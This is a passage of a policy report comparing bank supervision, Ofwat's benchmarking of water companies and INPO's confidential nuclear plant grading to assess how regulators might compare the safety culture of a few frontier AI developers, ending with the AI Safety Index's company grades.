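One of Wills's early uses for supervision is to spread good safety practices from one developer to another. This could work with only two developers, as long as one does something better than the other. With so few developers, though, it is hard to keep the source of a practice confidential. If a supervisor tells one of three developers about an effective way to handle employees' safety warnings, that developer can probably guess whose idea it was, and the developer that came up with it may be less open next time. The supervisor could ask that developer's permission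 first, or wait until it could publish the idea as general guidance.

### Capture and its remedies

Bennett thinks long contact makes companies and their supervisors more cooperative. A company that hides something can expect more intrusive inspections, and a supervisor that makes needless demands can expect slower answers. Long contact can also lead to regulatory capture, especially if supervisors hope to work for the company later. Outsiders will have trouble noticing capture because most of what the two sides exchange is confidential. Bennett accepts that supervision tends to make capture worse than other kinds of regulation do.

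One of the eight remedies Wills lists in his article is to carry out more horizontal reviews. These may expose a lenient team, and they also bring in examiners who don't work with the company every day. The first benefit shrinks when there are only two or three teams to compare, because it is hard to tell whether one is lenient or its company is simply better run. The second remains at first, but if the same specialists review the same three developers every year, they too will become familiar with them.

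Rotating supervisors between firms also works less well when there are few firms. The Federal Reserve required the heads of its teams to move on within five years. At the New York Fed they stayed for 2.3 years on average, which limits familiarity but leaves little time to learn how an enormous bank works. At that pace, someone rotating through 12 firms would return to the first after about 28 years, compared with about seven years for three AI developers. Moving between developers may also bring little fresh perspective if people at all of them share the same assumptions. An AI supervisor could widen the rotation by exchanging staff with regulators of aviation, banking or nuclear power.

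A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former supervisors from working for a company they supervised, can apply to any number of companies. It restricts them more when there are few, because three developers may offer a large share of the best jobs in the field. A strict rule could keep good people from becoming supervisors. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a review of research for the Basel Committee, found mixed results on banks' hiring of former supervisors, including evidence that banks took less risk afterward.

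Overlapping supervision can work even when there are few companies. Several federal and state authorities supervise parts of each large American bank, so a bank would have to win over more than one of them. This protection depends on each agency doing its own checking. The Federal Reserve now relies more on other agencies' examinations to avoid duplication, which saves banks time but removes some of the protection. Overlap can also backfire if companies may choose their supervisor. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, cite research showing that banks that switched between state and national supervision typically got a better rating from their new supervisor.

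Outsiders can review a supervisor even if it oversees only a few companies, but they need to know the job. The team for the Financial Stability Board's 2015 review, for instance, came from ten national authorities. There are few AI supervisors who could review one another this way, though auditors or bank supervisors could at least check whether an agency followed up on its own findings.

The other three remedies work even with a single company: moving supervisors out of its offices, hiring people with different outlooks, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. The New York Fed's teams spent about 90 percent of their hours at the banks in the decade before 2014 and about 55 percent in 2014. Moving supervisors out makes culture harder to supervise, because examiners have to be in the room to see who interrupts whom. The other two remedies have smaller drawbacks, but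 they are easy to do badly. For example, an official who has to object to everything soon becomes easy to ignore.

### Whether closer supervision changes banks

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, and a bank that ranks near the top of one district might rank much lower in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, reported that the top five banks in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

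The researchers matched top-ranked banks with lower-ranked ones in other districts that were similar in size, local market share, complexity and types of lending. The top-ranked banks' share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25 percent lower, and their earnings were steadier. The difference in risk was greater in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. The top-ranked banks, which were supervised more closely, were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that a 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility.

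This is good evidence that attention from supervisors matters, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the leading bank in a region may take fewer risks because it has a more valuable business to protect. The researchers checked for this and for differences between districts and got similar results, but they could not rule this explanation out. They also could measure only the hours of supervision, not its quality. All three worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer.

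The study is probably least informative about the very largest banks. JPMorgan Chase would be in the top five of any district, so there is no equally large bank with a lower rank to compare it with. The researchers had too few comparators, as the supervisors did. They also compared more supervision with somewhat less, while a new AI supervisor would start from almost none. They measured loans and earnings, which are at best indirect signs of culture.

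Other research supports the same conclusion. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study in which banks that had to be examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits, and two in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed.

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling a bank how it compares with its peers. Hirtle and colleagues say supervision might work by spreading good practice, giving risk managers more influence or pushing banks to improve their data, but their method can't separate the three. Badev and colleagues cite empirical work on inspections, stress tests and sanctions, but on benchmarking they write only that the insights supervisors pass on "are expected to lead to overall improvements in the industry."

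Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the banks how they compare and seeing whether those banks improved more. The Federal Reserve oversees enough small banks to do it, although the board of a small bank may react differently from the board of Citigroup. With only the eight largest, there are 70 ways to choose four, so if the feedback had no effect, the four banks that got it would still all improve more than the other four one time in 70. That result would be convincing, but a slightly imperfect one would be much less so. With three developers, if a supervisor gave the feedback to one, that developer would improve the most by luck one time in three.

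## English and Welsh water companies and the cost of losing a comparator

Over the past decade or so, Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, has had 16 to 18 companies to compare. It uses the comparisons to set prices, so losing a comparator can cost customers money. When two water companies merge, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to judge how much harm losing a comparator would do, and in some cases it has published an estimate in pounds.

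### Why Ofwat compares monopolies

Each water company has a regional monopoly, so households can't switch to a cheaper one. Every five years Ofwat limits what each company may charge, but the company knows much better than Ofwat how much it needs to spend on its pipes and pumps. If Ofwat set prices to cover each company's costs plus a reasonable profit, companies would have little reason to cut their costs, because they would have to cut their prices too.

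The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a solution in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). The regulator sets each firm's price at the average cost of the other firms:

*pᵢ* = (*C* − *cᵢ*) / (*n* − 1)

Here *pᵢ* is the price that firm *i* may charge, *cᵢ* is its own cost, *C* is the total of all the firms' costs and *n* is the number of firms. Suppose three companies spend £100, £110 and £120 a year per customer. The first may charge £115 and makes £15, the second may charge £110 and breaks even, and the third may charge £105 and loses £15. If the first company cuts its cost to £95, it can still charge £115, so it keeps the extra £5. The other two must each charge £2.50 less, so their customers benefit.

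This works with as few as two firms if they are identical and don't collude. Real companies face different conditions. For example, pumping water to scattered villages in the hills costs more than supplying a flat city. Shleifer suggested estimating statistically how such conditions affect costs and adjusting for them, which requires data from more firms. The regulator also has to be willing to let a high-cost firm lose money or fail.

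Ofwat uses a modified version of the same idea. Its models predict each company's costs from the size of its network, the population density, the terrain and the complexity of the work. Ofwat then ranks the companies by how their actual costs compare with the prediction, and expects lower-ranked companies to catch up with one near the top. According to Ofwat (2022), comparisons determine more than 80 percent of costs, which make up about 70 percent of what customers pay. Ofwat considers foreign companies poor substitutes because their geography and regulations differ too much.

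### Merger rules that protect comparison

Two water companies in different regions don't compete for households, so an ordinary merger review might find little wrong with combining them. Oxera's *Water mergers* explains that the special rules for water protect Ofwat's ability to compare companies instead. (Oxera is a consultancy that advised Pennon, the buyer in three of the mergers discussed here.)

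Until November 2015, the CMA had to investigate in depth any merger of water companies that each had more than £10 million in turnover. Now Ofwat first gives its opinion, and the CMA can approve a merger without an in-depth investigation if it is unlikely to "prejudice" Ofwat's comparisons between companies, if its benefits to customers outweigh the harm to those comparisons, or if the companies offer a suitable remedy. To assess prejudice, the CMA asks whether the merger would make the comparisons worse and, if so, whether the damage is serious enough.

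The rules don't set a minimum number of companies. According to CMS's *Vivendi Water UK PLC and First Aqua (JV Co) Limited*, an earlier competition authority considered whether each merger does more harm than the one before. It also considered a European Commission statement that the minimum should be no higher than effective regulation requires, but that statement included no number.

### What Bournemouth and Dee Valley were worth

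In 2015 Pennon, which owned South West Water, bought Bournemouth Water, reducing the number of comparators from 18 to 17. Ofwat had just ranked Bournemouth first and South West second for efficiency in wholesale costs, which cover everything except customer services such as billing. The CMA's *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of harm from such a merger.

The precision effect is that Ofwat's cost estimates become less certain when it loses a data point. The CMA calculated that the margin of error would widen from 4.90 to 5.08 percent. That comes to about £350,000 a year for an average company, or £6.3 million for an industry with £5.2 billion in annual wholesale revenue. Customers wouldn't necessarily pay this, because a less certain estimate may be too low as easily as too high. They would lose if Ofwat became less sure of its figures and gave in more often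 when companies asked for more money.

The benchmark effect is the loss of a company that sets the standard for the others. The CMA first recalculated the previous price review as if the two companies had already merged, which made the efficiency target about 0.65 percentage points easier. It then tried to predict the effect on the next review. Bournemouth's business plan suggested that it would drop out of the top quarter anyway, in which case the merger would do no harm. When the CMA allowed for companies moving up or down the ranking unexpectedly, it estimated a cost to customers of £9 million over 25 years. The result depended heavily on a forecast of how Bournemouth, a small company, would rank, and the CMA thought the true cost lay between zero and £9 million.

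Bournemouth was also among the best at avoiding interruptions to supply and complaints about water quality. The CMA estimated that losing it as a comparator could lead to easier service targets, costing customers £15 million to £23 million over five years. The CMA still approved the merger, partly because the companies would keep reporting their service separately until 2020. Ofwat had wanted remedies, but the CMA couldn't consider any without first finding prejudice.

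A year later Severn Trent agreed to buy Dee Valley. Their regulated turnovers were £1.5 billion and £25 million. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Severn Trent Plc of Dee Valley Group plc* (2016) reports that the merger would reduce the number of comparators from 17 to 16. Severn Trent found harm in only a few scenarios. The largest estimates were £3.3 million over 30 years for wholesale costs and £3.5 million over five years for retail costs, and the CMA thought an error had inflated the retail figure. Dee Valley was rarely among the leading companies. It stood out for the share of its customers with low water pressure, but Ofwat saw little benchmarking value in a company that was unusual because it performed poorly.

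The CMA approved this merger without an in-depth investigation, but noted that each further merger may do more harm than the last. It also noted that Ofwat had found it harder to build reliable models for sewage, where there were 10 companies, than for water, where there were 18.

### The remedy for Bristol

Pennon bought Bristol Water in 2021, and this time the CMA found a realistic prospect of prejudice. The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* (2022) omits the estimates in pounds for confidentiality but describes the dispute over them. Oxera, working for Pennon, found that the merger would reduce the industry's cost allowance in at least 90 percent of its scenarios for future price reviews. Ofwat changed some of the assumptions and found that the merger would increase the allowance. At least 90 percent of the difference came from whether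 Oxera and Ofwat counted Severn Trent's Welsh subsidiary, the successor to Dee Valley, as a separate company. The CMA considered both choices reasonable.

Ofwat was also worried about the effect on companies outside the merger. South West and Bristol differ in population density, and combining their data would change Ofwat's estimate of how density affects costs. Some other companies would then get more money and some less, even though their efficiency hadn't changed. Pennon replied that Ofwat could regulate with far fewer comparators. The CMA found this credible only if Ofwat substantially rethought its method.

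In March 2022 the CMA accepted a remedy that let Pennon keep both companies. Pennon agreed to report their wholesale costs separately and to accept separate price limits for each company from April 2025. Ofwat had said that separate reports wouldn't be enough, because separate price limits would give managers a stronger reason to divide shared costs accurately. When Pennon bought a third company, SES Water, in 2024, the CMA still counted Bristol as a separate comparator.

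### Leading, unusual and average companies

The effect of a merger on the regulator's benchmark depends on which companies merge. Suppose five companies of equal size have costs of £90, £95, £100, £105 and £110, and the regulator sets the benchmark at the upper quartile, here the second-lowest cost, £95. If the cheapest company merges with the most expensive and their costs average out at £100, the upper quartile of the remaining four rises to £98.75, which gives every company an easier target. If the companies at £100 and £105 merge instead, the two cheapest companies remain and the upper quartile falls to £93.75.

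The second merger seems to have toughened the target, but no company has improved. The usual quartile formula gives more weight to the cheapest company when there are four companies instead of five. Ofwat called this a "formula effect" when Pennon argued that buying SES would make the benchmark more demanding, according to the CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024). The CMA found a realistic prospect of prejudice in that case too.

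A cost model that looks more precise can also be misleading. If a low-cost company merges with a high-cost one, costs vary less between companies and the model may seem to fit better. But the regulator can no longer see that two companies doing similar work had very different costs, which may have been the most useful information in the data.

A company can also be valuable because it works in unusual conditions. If every company served an equally crowded area, Ofwat couldn't estimate the effect of population density. An average company in ordinary conditions adds some precision but is easier to do without.

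### When firms move the yardstick together

Shleifer recognised that firms could defeat his scheme by colluding. A firm that lets its own costs rise by £1 per customer loses £1 per customer, because its price depends only on the other firms' costs. If all the firms let their costs rise by £1, their prices also rise by £1 and none of them loses money. Customers pay the extra £1, and managers don't have to work as hard to control costs.

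Even two cooperating firms can weaken the scheme. Suppose two firms of equal size share their profits, through a secret agreement or a common owner. If the scheme compares *n* firms and one of the two saves £1 per customer, the other's price falls by £1/(*n* − 1), so together they keep only the rest. They keep 94 pence of each pound saved when there are 17 firms, 50 pence when there are three, and nothing when there are two. By this measure, common ownership of South West and Bristol weakens the incentive to save only slightly, but in an industry of three it would halve the incentive.

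Collusion is also easier to maintain among a few firms, because each can see whether the others are keeping to the agreement. A regulator that publishes every firm's results by name makes this checking even easier.

There doesn't seem to be a known case of English or Welsh water companies agreeing to keep their costs up, and a company near the top of Ofwat's ranking has good reasons to stay there. Cases of a single company falsifying its own figures are better documented. In 2019 Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million, mostly as rebates to customers, after Ofwat found that it had deliberately misreported the performance of its sewage works.

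Frontier AI developers could lower the benchmark for safety culture without a secret agreement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If all three leading developers had such a rule, a lapse at one could lower the standard at all three, and none would look like an outlier. They could also agree through a trade body to define safety incidents narrowly. The same trade body might spread good safety practices, so a supervisor can't assume similar behaviour is a sign of collusion.

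### Culture has no cost function

The two effects that the CMA separated apply to culture as well. If one of three AI developers disappeared, its supervisor would know less about what is normal. If that developer had been the only one where safety staff could delay a product launch, the supervisor would also lose its best evidence that a company can work this way and stay in business. A company's unusually bad culture may be more useful to its supervisor than Dee Valley's poor water pressure was to Ofwat, because examiners need to learn what early signs of trouble look like.

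Losing a comparator is much harder to value when the comparison is of safety culture. Ofwat can value the loss for water companies because it has a cost function, an equation that predicts what a company should spend given what it has to do. Even then, the gap between predicted and actual costs reflects inefficiency, chance and whatever the equation leaves out. Culture has no such equation, and frequent objections from a safety team could come from an open culture or from reckless plans. Without a prediction, a supervisor can't adjust for the differences between developers. It also can't put a price on a lost comparator, because no customer's bill depends on the comparison.

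The Bristol remedy would also work less well for safety culture. Pipes in Bristol and Cornwall still have different costs when one company owns both, but people in two offices that report to the same executives will probably come to behave more alike. Google combined its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under one chief executive in 2023. Separate reporting might have preserved each group's spending figures, but it couldn't have kept their cultures independent.

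An extra comparator can be worth having even if it is flawed. When the CMA reconsidered some of Ofwat's price decisions in March 2026, it needed to estimate how closely water companies' share prices follow the market, which affects the return investors expect. Only Severn Trent and United Utilities had enough good data. Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026) reports that the CMA added Pennon, whose data were relatively clean only from October 2021, because relying on two companies seemed worse. A supervisor comparing two or three leading AI developers might likewise add another that is some months behind.

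Water regulation may soon rely less on comparison. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) recommended supervising each company individually alongside the industry-wide benchmarking that dominates Ofwat's price reviews, and merging Ofwat into a new regulator. The government accepted much of this in a 2026 policy paper. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the paper's criticism that the current model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking" and can miss problems at particular companies. The new regulator would have a team for each company, much like the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks. In the EFRA Committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), members of Parliament warned that working so closely with the companies could lead to regulatory capture.

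## Nuclear operators and confidential ranking among peers

Once a year, the chief executives of American nuclear operators learn the safety grade of every nuclear plant in the country, by name, and they keep the grades from the public. This approach falls between that of Ofwat, which publishes water companies' results by name, and that of the Central Bank of Ireland, which kept names out of its findings.

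The grades come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO is a private organization, and its board consists of senior executives of the companies it evaluates. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plants and enforces the law. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counted 27 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. INPO now lists 22.

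INPO grades plant sites rather than companies, which gives it more comparators than it has members. In 2010, 26 companies ran 66 sites.

### How a plant gets its grade

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other operators for that one review. Ireland borrowed Dutch assessors for a single exercise, whereas INPO borrows people from the industry all the time, including more than 600 for short assignments in 2006.

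The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and then writes its report. It watches control room crews handle simulated emergencies and compares what it sees with performance objectives that INPO wrote with the industry's help. It also assesses safety culture. The team often tells the chief executive in person about impressions that are too subjective for the written report.

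The overall grade runs from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO describes the grade as a comparison with standards of excellence, so in principle every plant could get a 1. But INPO reports that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant while its standards rose substantially. The grade is therefore partly a ranking in effect. A plant that improves only as fast as the standards will keep the same grade.

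### Who learns the grade

As of 2010, the information spread in this order:

1. **The plant's own chief executive** hears the grade privately when the evaluation ends.
2. **The other chief executives** hear it at INPO's annual conference, usually in November. INPO's president takes them into a closed room without their staff and shows them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot.
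3. **Everyone else at the conference** hears only which plants got a 1, when INPO congratulates them at dinner.
4. **The insurer**, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), can read the ratings at INPO's office but can't take copies away.
5. **The NRC** can read a plant's results at the plant if the operator agrees, and INPO encourages operators to agree. INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.
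6. **Other plants** can read useful lessons on a private website, after INPO has removed the name of the plant concerned.

The public sees none of this. A campaign group used freedom of information law to request INPO reports that the NRC held, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

When INPO congratulates the best plants at dinner, it reveals little about which plants are the worst. If 40 percent of sites are rated 1 and 10 to 15 percent are rated 3 or 4, a site that INPO doesn't mention still has at least a 75 percent chance of being rated 2.

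Identifiability limited what the Central Bank could publish in the Irish review, but INPO makes use of it. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 learns this at the exit meeting, and in November some two dozen people who run the same kind of plant find out too. The executive can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the business. They can also help, and companies do lend experts to struggling plants. The secrecy makes this easier, since an executive can admit to a serious problem without it appearing in the newspaper the next day.

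Wanting to avoid a poor grade in front of their peers also gives operators a reason to look good for the evaluators. They know when the team is coming, and it is on site for only two weeks every two years.

### What stands behind the pressure

Insurance gives plants a reason to improve besides avoiding embarrassment. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, lists insurance rates alongside industry pressure among the things that hold plants to account. NEIL covers owners for damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost output, and it charges less for sites with top ratings. It also requires its policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2010 no company had tried the second option. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix its problems. As of 2007 it had never done so, but a suspended company would have had trouble getting insurance.

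The NRC can order a plant to shut down. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO several times persuaded companies to close plants or delay their start-up. Those companies would have known that the NRC might order them to do so if they refused.

Finally, each company has a direct stake in how the others run their plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. NEIL is a mutual insurer, so its members also share one another's losses. The political risk may be even larger. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident stalled an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to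 abandon it.

### Rees's account and Peach Bottom

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared exposure. Rees describes the utilities before Three Mile Island as isolated baronies that took little interest in one another's plants. The accident showed them that the worst operator could ruin the rest. Rees argues that INPO then built a community with its own professional norms, and that operators followed those norms largely because their peers expected it. He calls this "communitarian regulation".

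The Peach Bottom case did the most for INPO's reputation. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, in Pennsylvania, and from December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote letters, but did not get a satisfactory response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and INPO criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

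The industry seems right to have concluded that INPO had real power, but Peach Bottom is better evidence for the combination of INPO and the NRC than for INPO by itself. Confidential pressure alone had failed for more than two years, and a public order from the regulator ended the stalemate.

Performance did improve across the industry. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven.

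It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and estimated that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but that estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

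The chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Like nuclear operators, chemical companies were exposed to each other's accidents, since an accident at one pushed down the share prices of others with similar operations. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports Andrew King's finding that these spillovers shrank after the programme began, but that the programme didn't cause its members to improve their performance. It reassured investors without making the plants safer. Companies can therefore share the risk of an accident without policing one another, which makes INPO's inspections and insurance links look more important than the shared risk.

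### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole measured about four inches by five and was six inches deep. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner had missed several chances to spot it. Outside evaluators on a two-year cycle would have visited about twice in that time. A later task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience of such leaks. Sharing such experience between plants was one of INPO's main jobs.

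Because INPO's grades are secret, outsiders can't look up what grade Davis-Besse had while the hole was growing. They therefore can't tell whether INPO's evaluators saw signs of a poor safety culture and failed to get action, or didn't see any. The NRC missed the problem too, so the case doesn't show that a public regulator would have done better.

INPO called the event a "defining moment" and required managers and supervisors at every plant to discuss the case. In 2004 the industry wrote down eight principles of a strong safety culture, such as "decision-making reflects safety first". INPO had been comparing plants for more than two decades when it added the principles to its performance objectives in 2005.

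### Objections to a private club

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The same people are members, funders, directors and reviewers. INPO has belonged to the industry from the start, so "capture" is hardly the right word. Its protection against leniency is that a careless member could seriously harm the others.

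Jack Devanney, a reactor designer, argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't want new competitors, and that INPO pursues safety without considering cost. He has an obvious interest, but incumbents could use high standards to keep rivals out.

Newcomers have been slow to join. A start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility that runs ten. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs took part in INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled its own rules. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

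The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by saying the industry has a robust safety culture, and he considers INPO's process far more intrusive than the NRC's. If operators cooperate with INPO partly because the NRC might step in, relying on INPO to replace NRC inspections could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

### Reviewers from other countries

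Many countries have only one nuclear operator, so they can't run a scheme like INPO's on their own. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gives them foreign reviewers. Operators founded it in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, and NucNet reports that it now includes every company operating the world's 460 or so nuclear power units.

WANO works through regional centres. The one in Atlanta, alongside INPO, covers plants in places including Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Each of those four countries has a single operator. Canadian engineers who run reactors of the same basic design can review a Romanian plant, which has no domestic rival to compare itself with. At American plants, a WANO review with international peers replaces an INPO evaluation about every six years.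 Operators also compare results in person, as at a conference where more than 70 delegates from 26 countries and areas benchmarked their plants (WANO, 2025).

Pooling across borders solves the shortage of comparators better than the Irish arrangement did, because the foreign plants remain available to visit in later years. But WANO has no worldwide equivalent of the NRC or NEIL behind it, and national differences in regulation make it easier for an operator to argue that a comparison is unfair.

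Fukushima exposed a different limit. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, cut off its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors. Japan had about eleven nuclear operators at the time, its own INPO-style body since 2005 and membership of WANO. It also had a useful comparison in the Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake but survived. It stood almost 15 metres above sea level, while the damaged reactors at Fukushima stood about 10 metres above it.

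Before 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how well people operated a plant and gave little attention to whether its design could withstand a rare disaster. A plant with excellent crews could still sit too low to be safe from a tsunami, and more peers would not have helped much if none of them had been asked to look at the sea wall. After the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to extend reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design, and to review each plant every four years instead of every six. Japan replaced its own body with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute in 2012.

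### Would it work for AI developers?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary industry bodies can help make frontier AI safer, because the companies have the expertise and resources. Other proposals are modeled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an existing candidate for such a body in AI. Its members have agreed to share some information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the Forum doesn't send teams from rival companies into members' offices or grade the members.

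AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' exposure to one another's accidents. A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them. But a smaller accident might send the company's customers to its rivals. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so no other utility could hope to win Three Mile Island's customers. INPO says its members kept sharing safety information after electricity markets opened to competition, which is encouraging, though by then they had been sharing it for years.

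A peer ranking of AI developers would mostly lack outside backing. No American agency licenses the developers as the NRC licenses reactor operators, and they have no mutual insurer whose coverage they need to operate, so a developer that disliked its grade could leave.

Secrecy between companies would also be a bigger problem for AI developers than for nuclear operators. A visiting engineer can learn how another plant schedules its maintenance without taking any of its business. Someone from OpenAI who spent two weeks watching how Anthropic trains and tests a model would learn things that Anthropic spends billions to discover. Reviewers could look only at matters such as how the company handles employees' warnings, but Fukushima is a reason to worry about reviews that leave out the technology.

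The group of frontier developers is also very small. In 2010, the six or seven visiting peers on an INPO team could come from 25 other companies. With three developers, they would all come from the other two, and the company under review would soon send its own people to review them. Each company would have a reason to go easy on the others, or to be harsh with a competitor. In the closed meeting, the chief executive with the worst grade would face two others, both competing for the same customers.

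A developer could find more reviewers abroad, as a Romanian plant does. Political rivalry doesn't rule this out, since Soviet and American operators both took part in WANO's founding meeting in Moscow in 1989. But American and Chinese AI companies would be harder to persuade than those operators were. The Soviet Union had just suffered the worst accident in the industry's history, and neither side considered the running of civilian power plants a secret to keep from the other.

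## Published ratings of AI developers

Public ratings of AI developers are based mostly on company documents and news reports. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant, but their grades are never made public. The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both rate companies. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index with a similar name that rates only the companies' models, by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

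### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. It rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mainly from public documents, test results and the press. They also sent every company 35 questions, and five answered.

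Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. They applied a fixed standard based on written descriptions of what each grade requires. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

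| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | 0.5 | No |
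| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | 0.5 | No |

Anthropic rates higher than its rivals but not well overall. It earned a B for governance and a B+ for sharing information. But on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, it tied with OpenAI for the best grade, a D+. On the grading scale, a D means a weak strategy.

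Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Those are the four highest-ranked companies, so a ranking alone might have hidden these changes.

### How much of it is about culture

The governance domain has four indicators. Three cover the company's legal structure, whether its whistleblowing policy is public, and the quality of that policy. Only the fourth, on reporting culture and track record, concerns how people in the company behave. It covers past whistleblowing cases, non-disclosure agreements, leaks, resignations over safety, and what leaders say about dissent. Some indicators in other domains also record conduct, such as how a company responded after its product harmed someone, but they reveal little about who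 speaks up in a meeting. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture.

Meta's governance grade shows how the institute turns evidence into a score. On structure, the institute notes only that Meta is a for-profit company. For the policy, it used Meta's public harassment policy and Meta's answers to the questions to score 29 items, in five groups, from 0 to 10. Meta averaged 6.9 for reporting channels, 5.7 for protecting whistleblowers, 1.6 for investigations, 2.0 for checking that the system works and 7.5 for provisions specific to AI. The average of the five is 4.7. Meta got full marks for protecting employees who report breaches of its AI safety framework, although it said in its answers that a protocol for such reports was still being developed.

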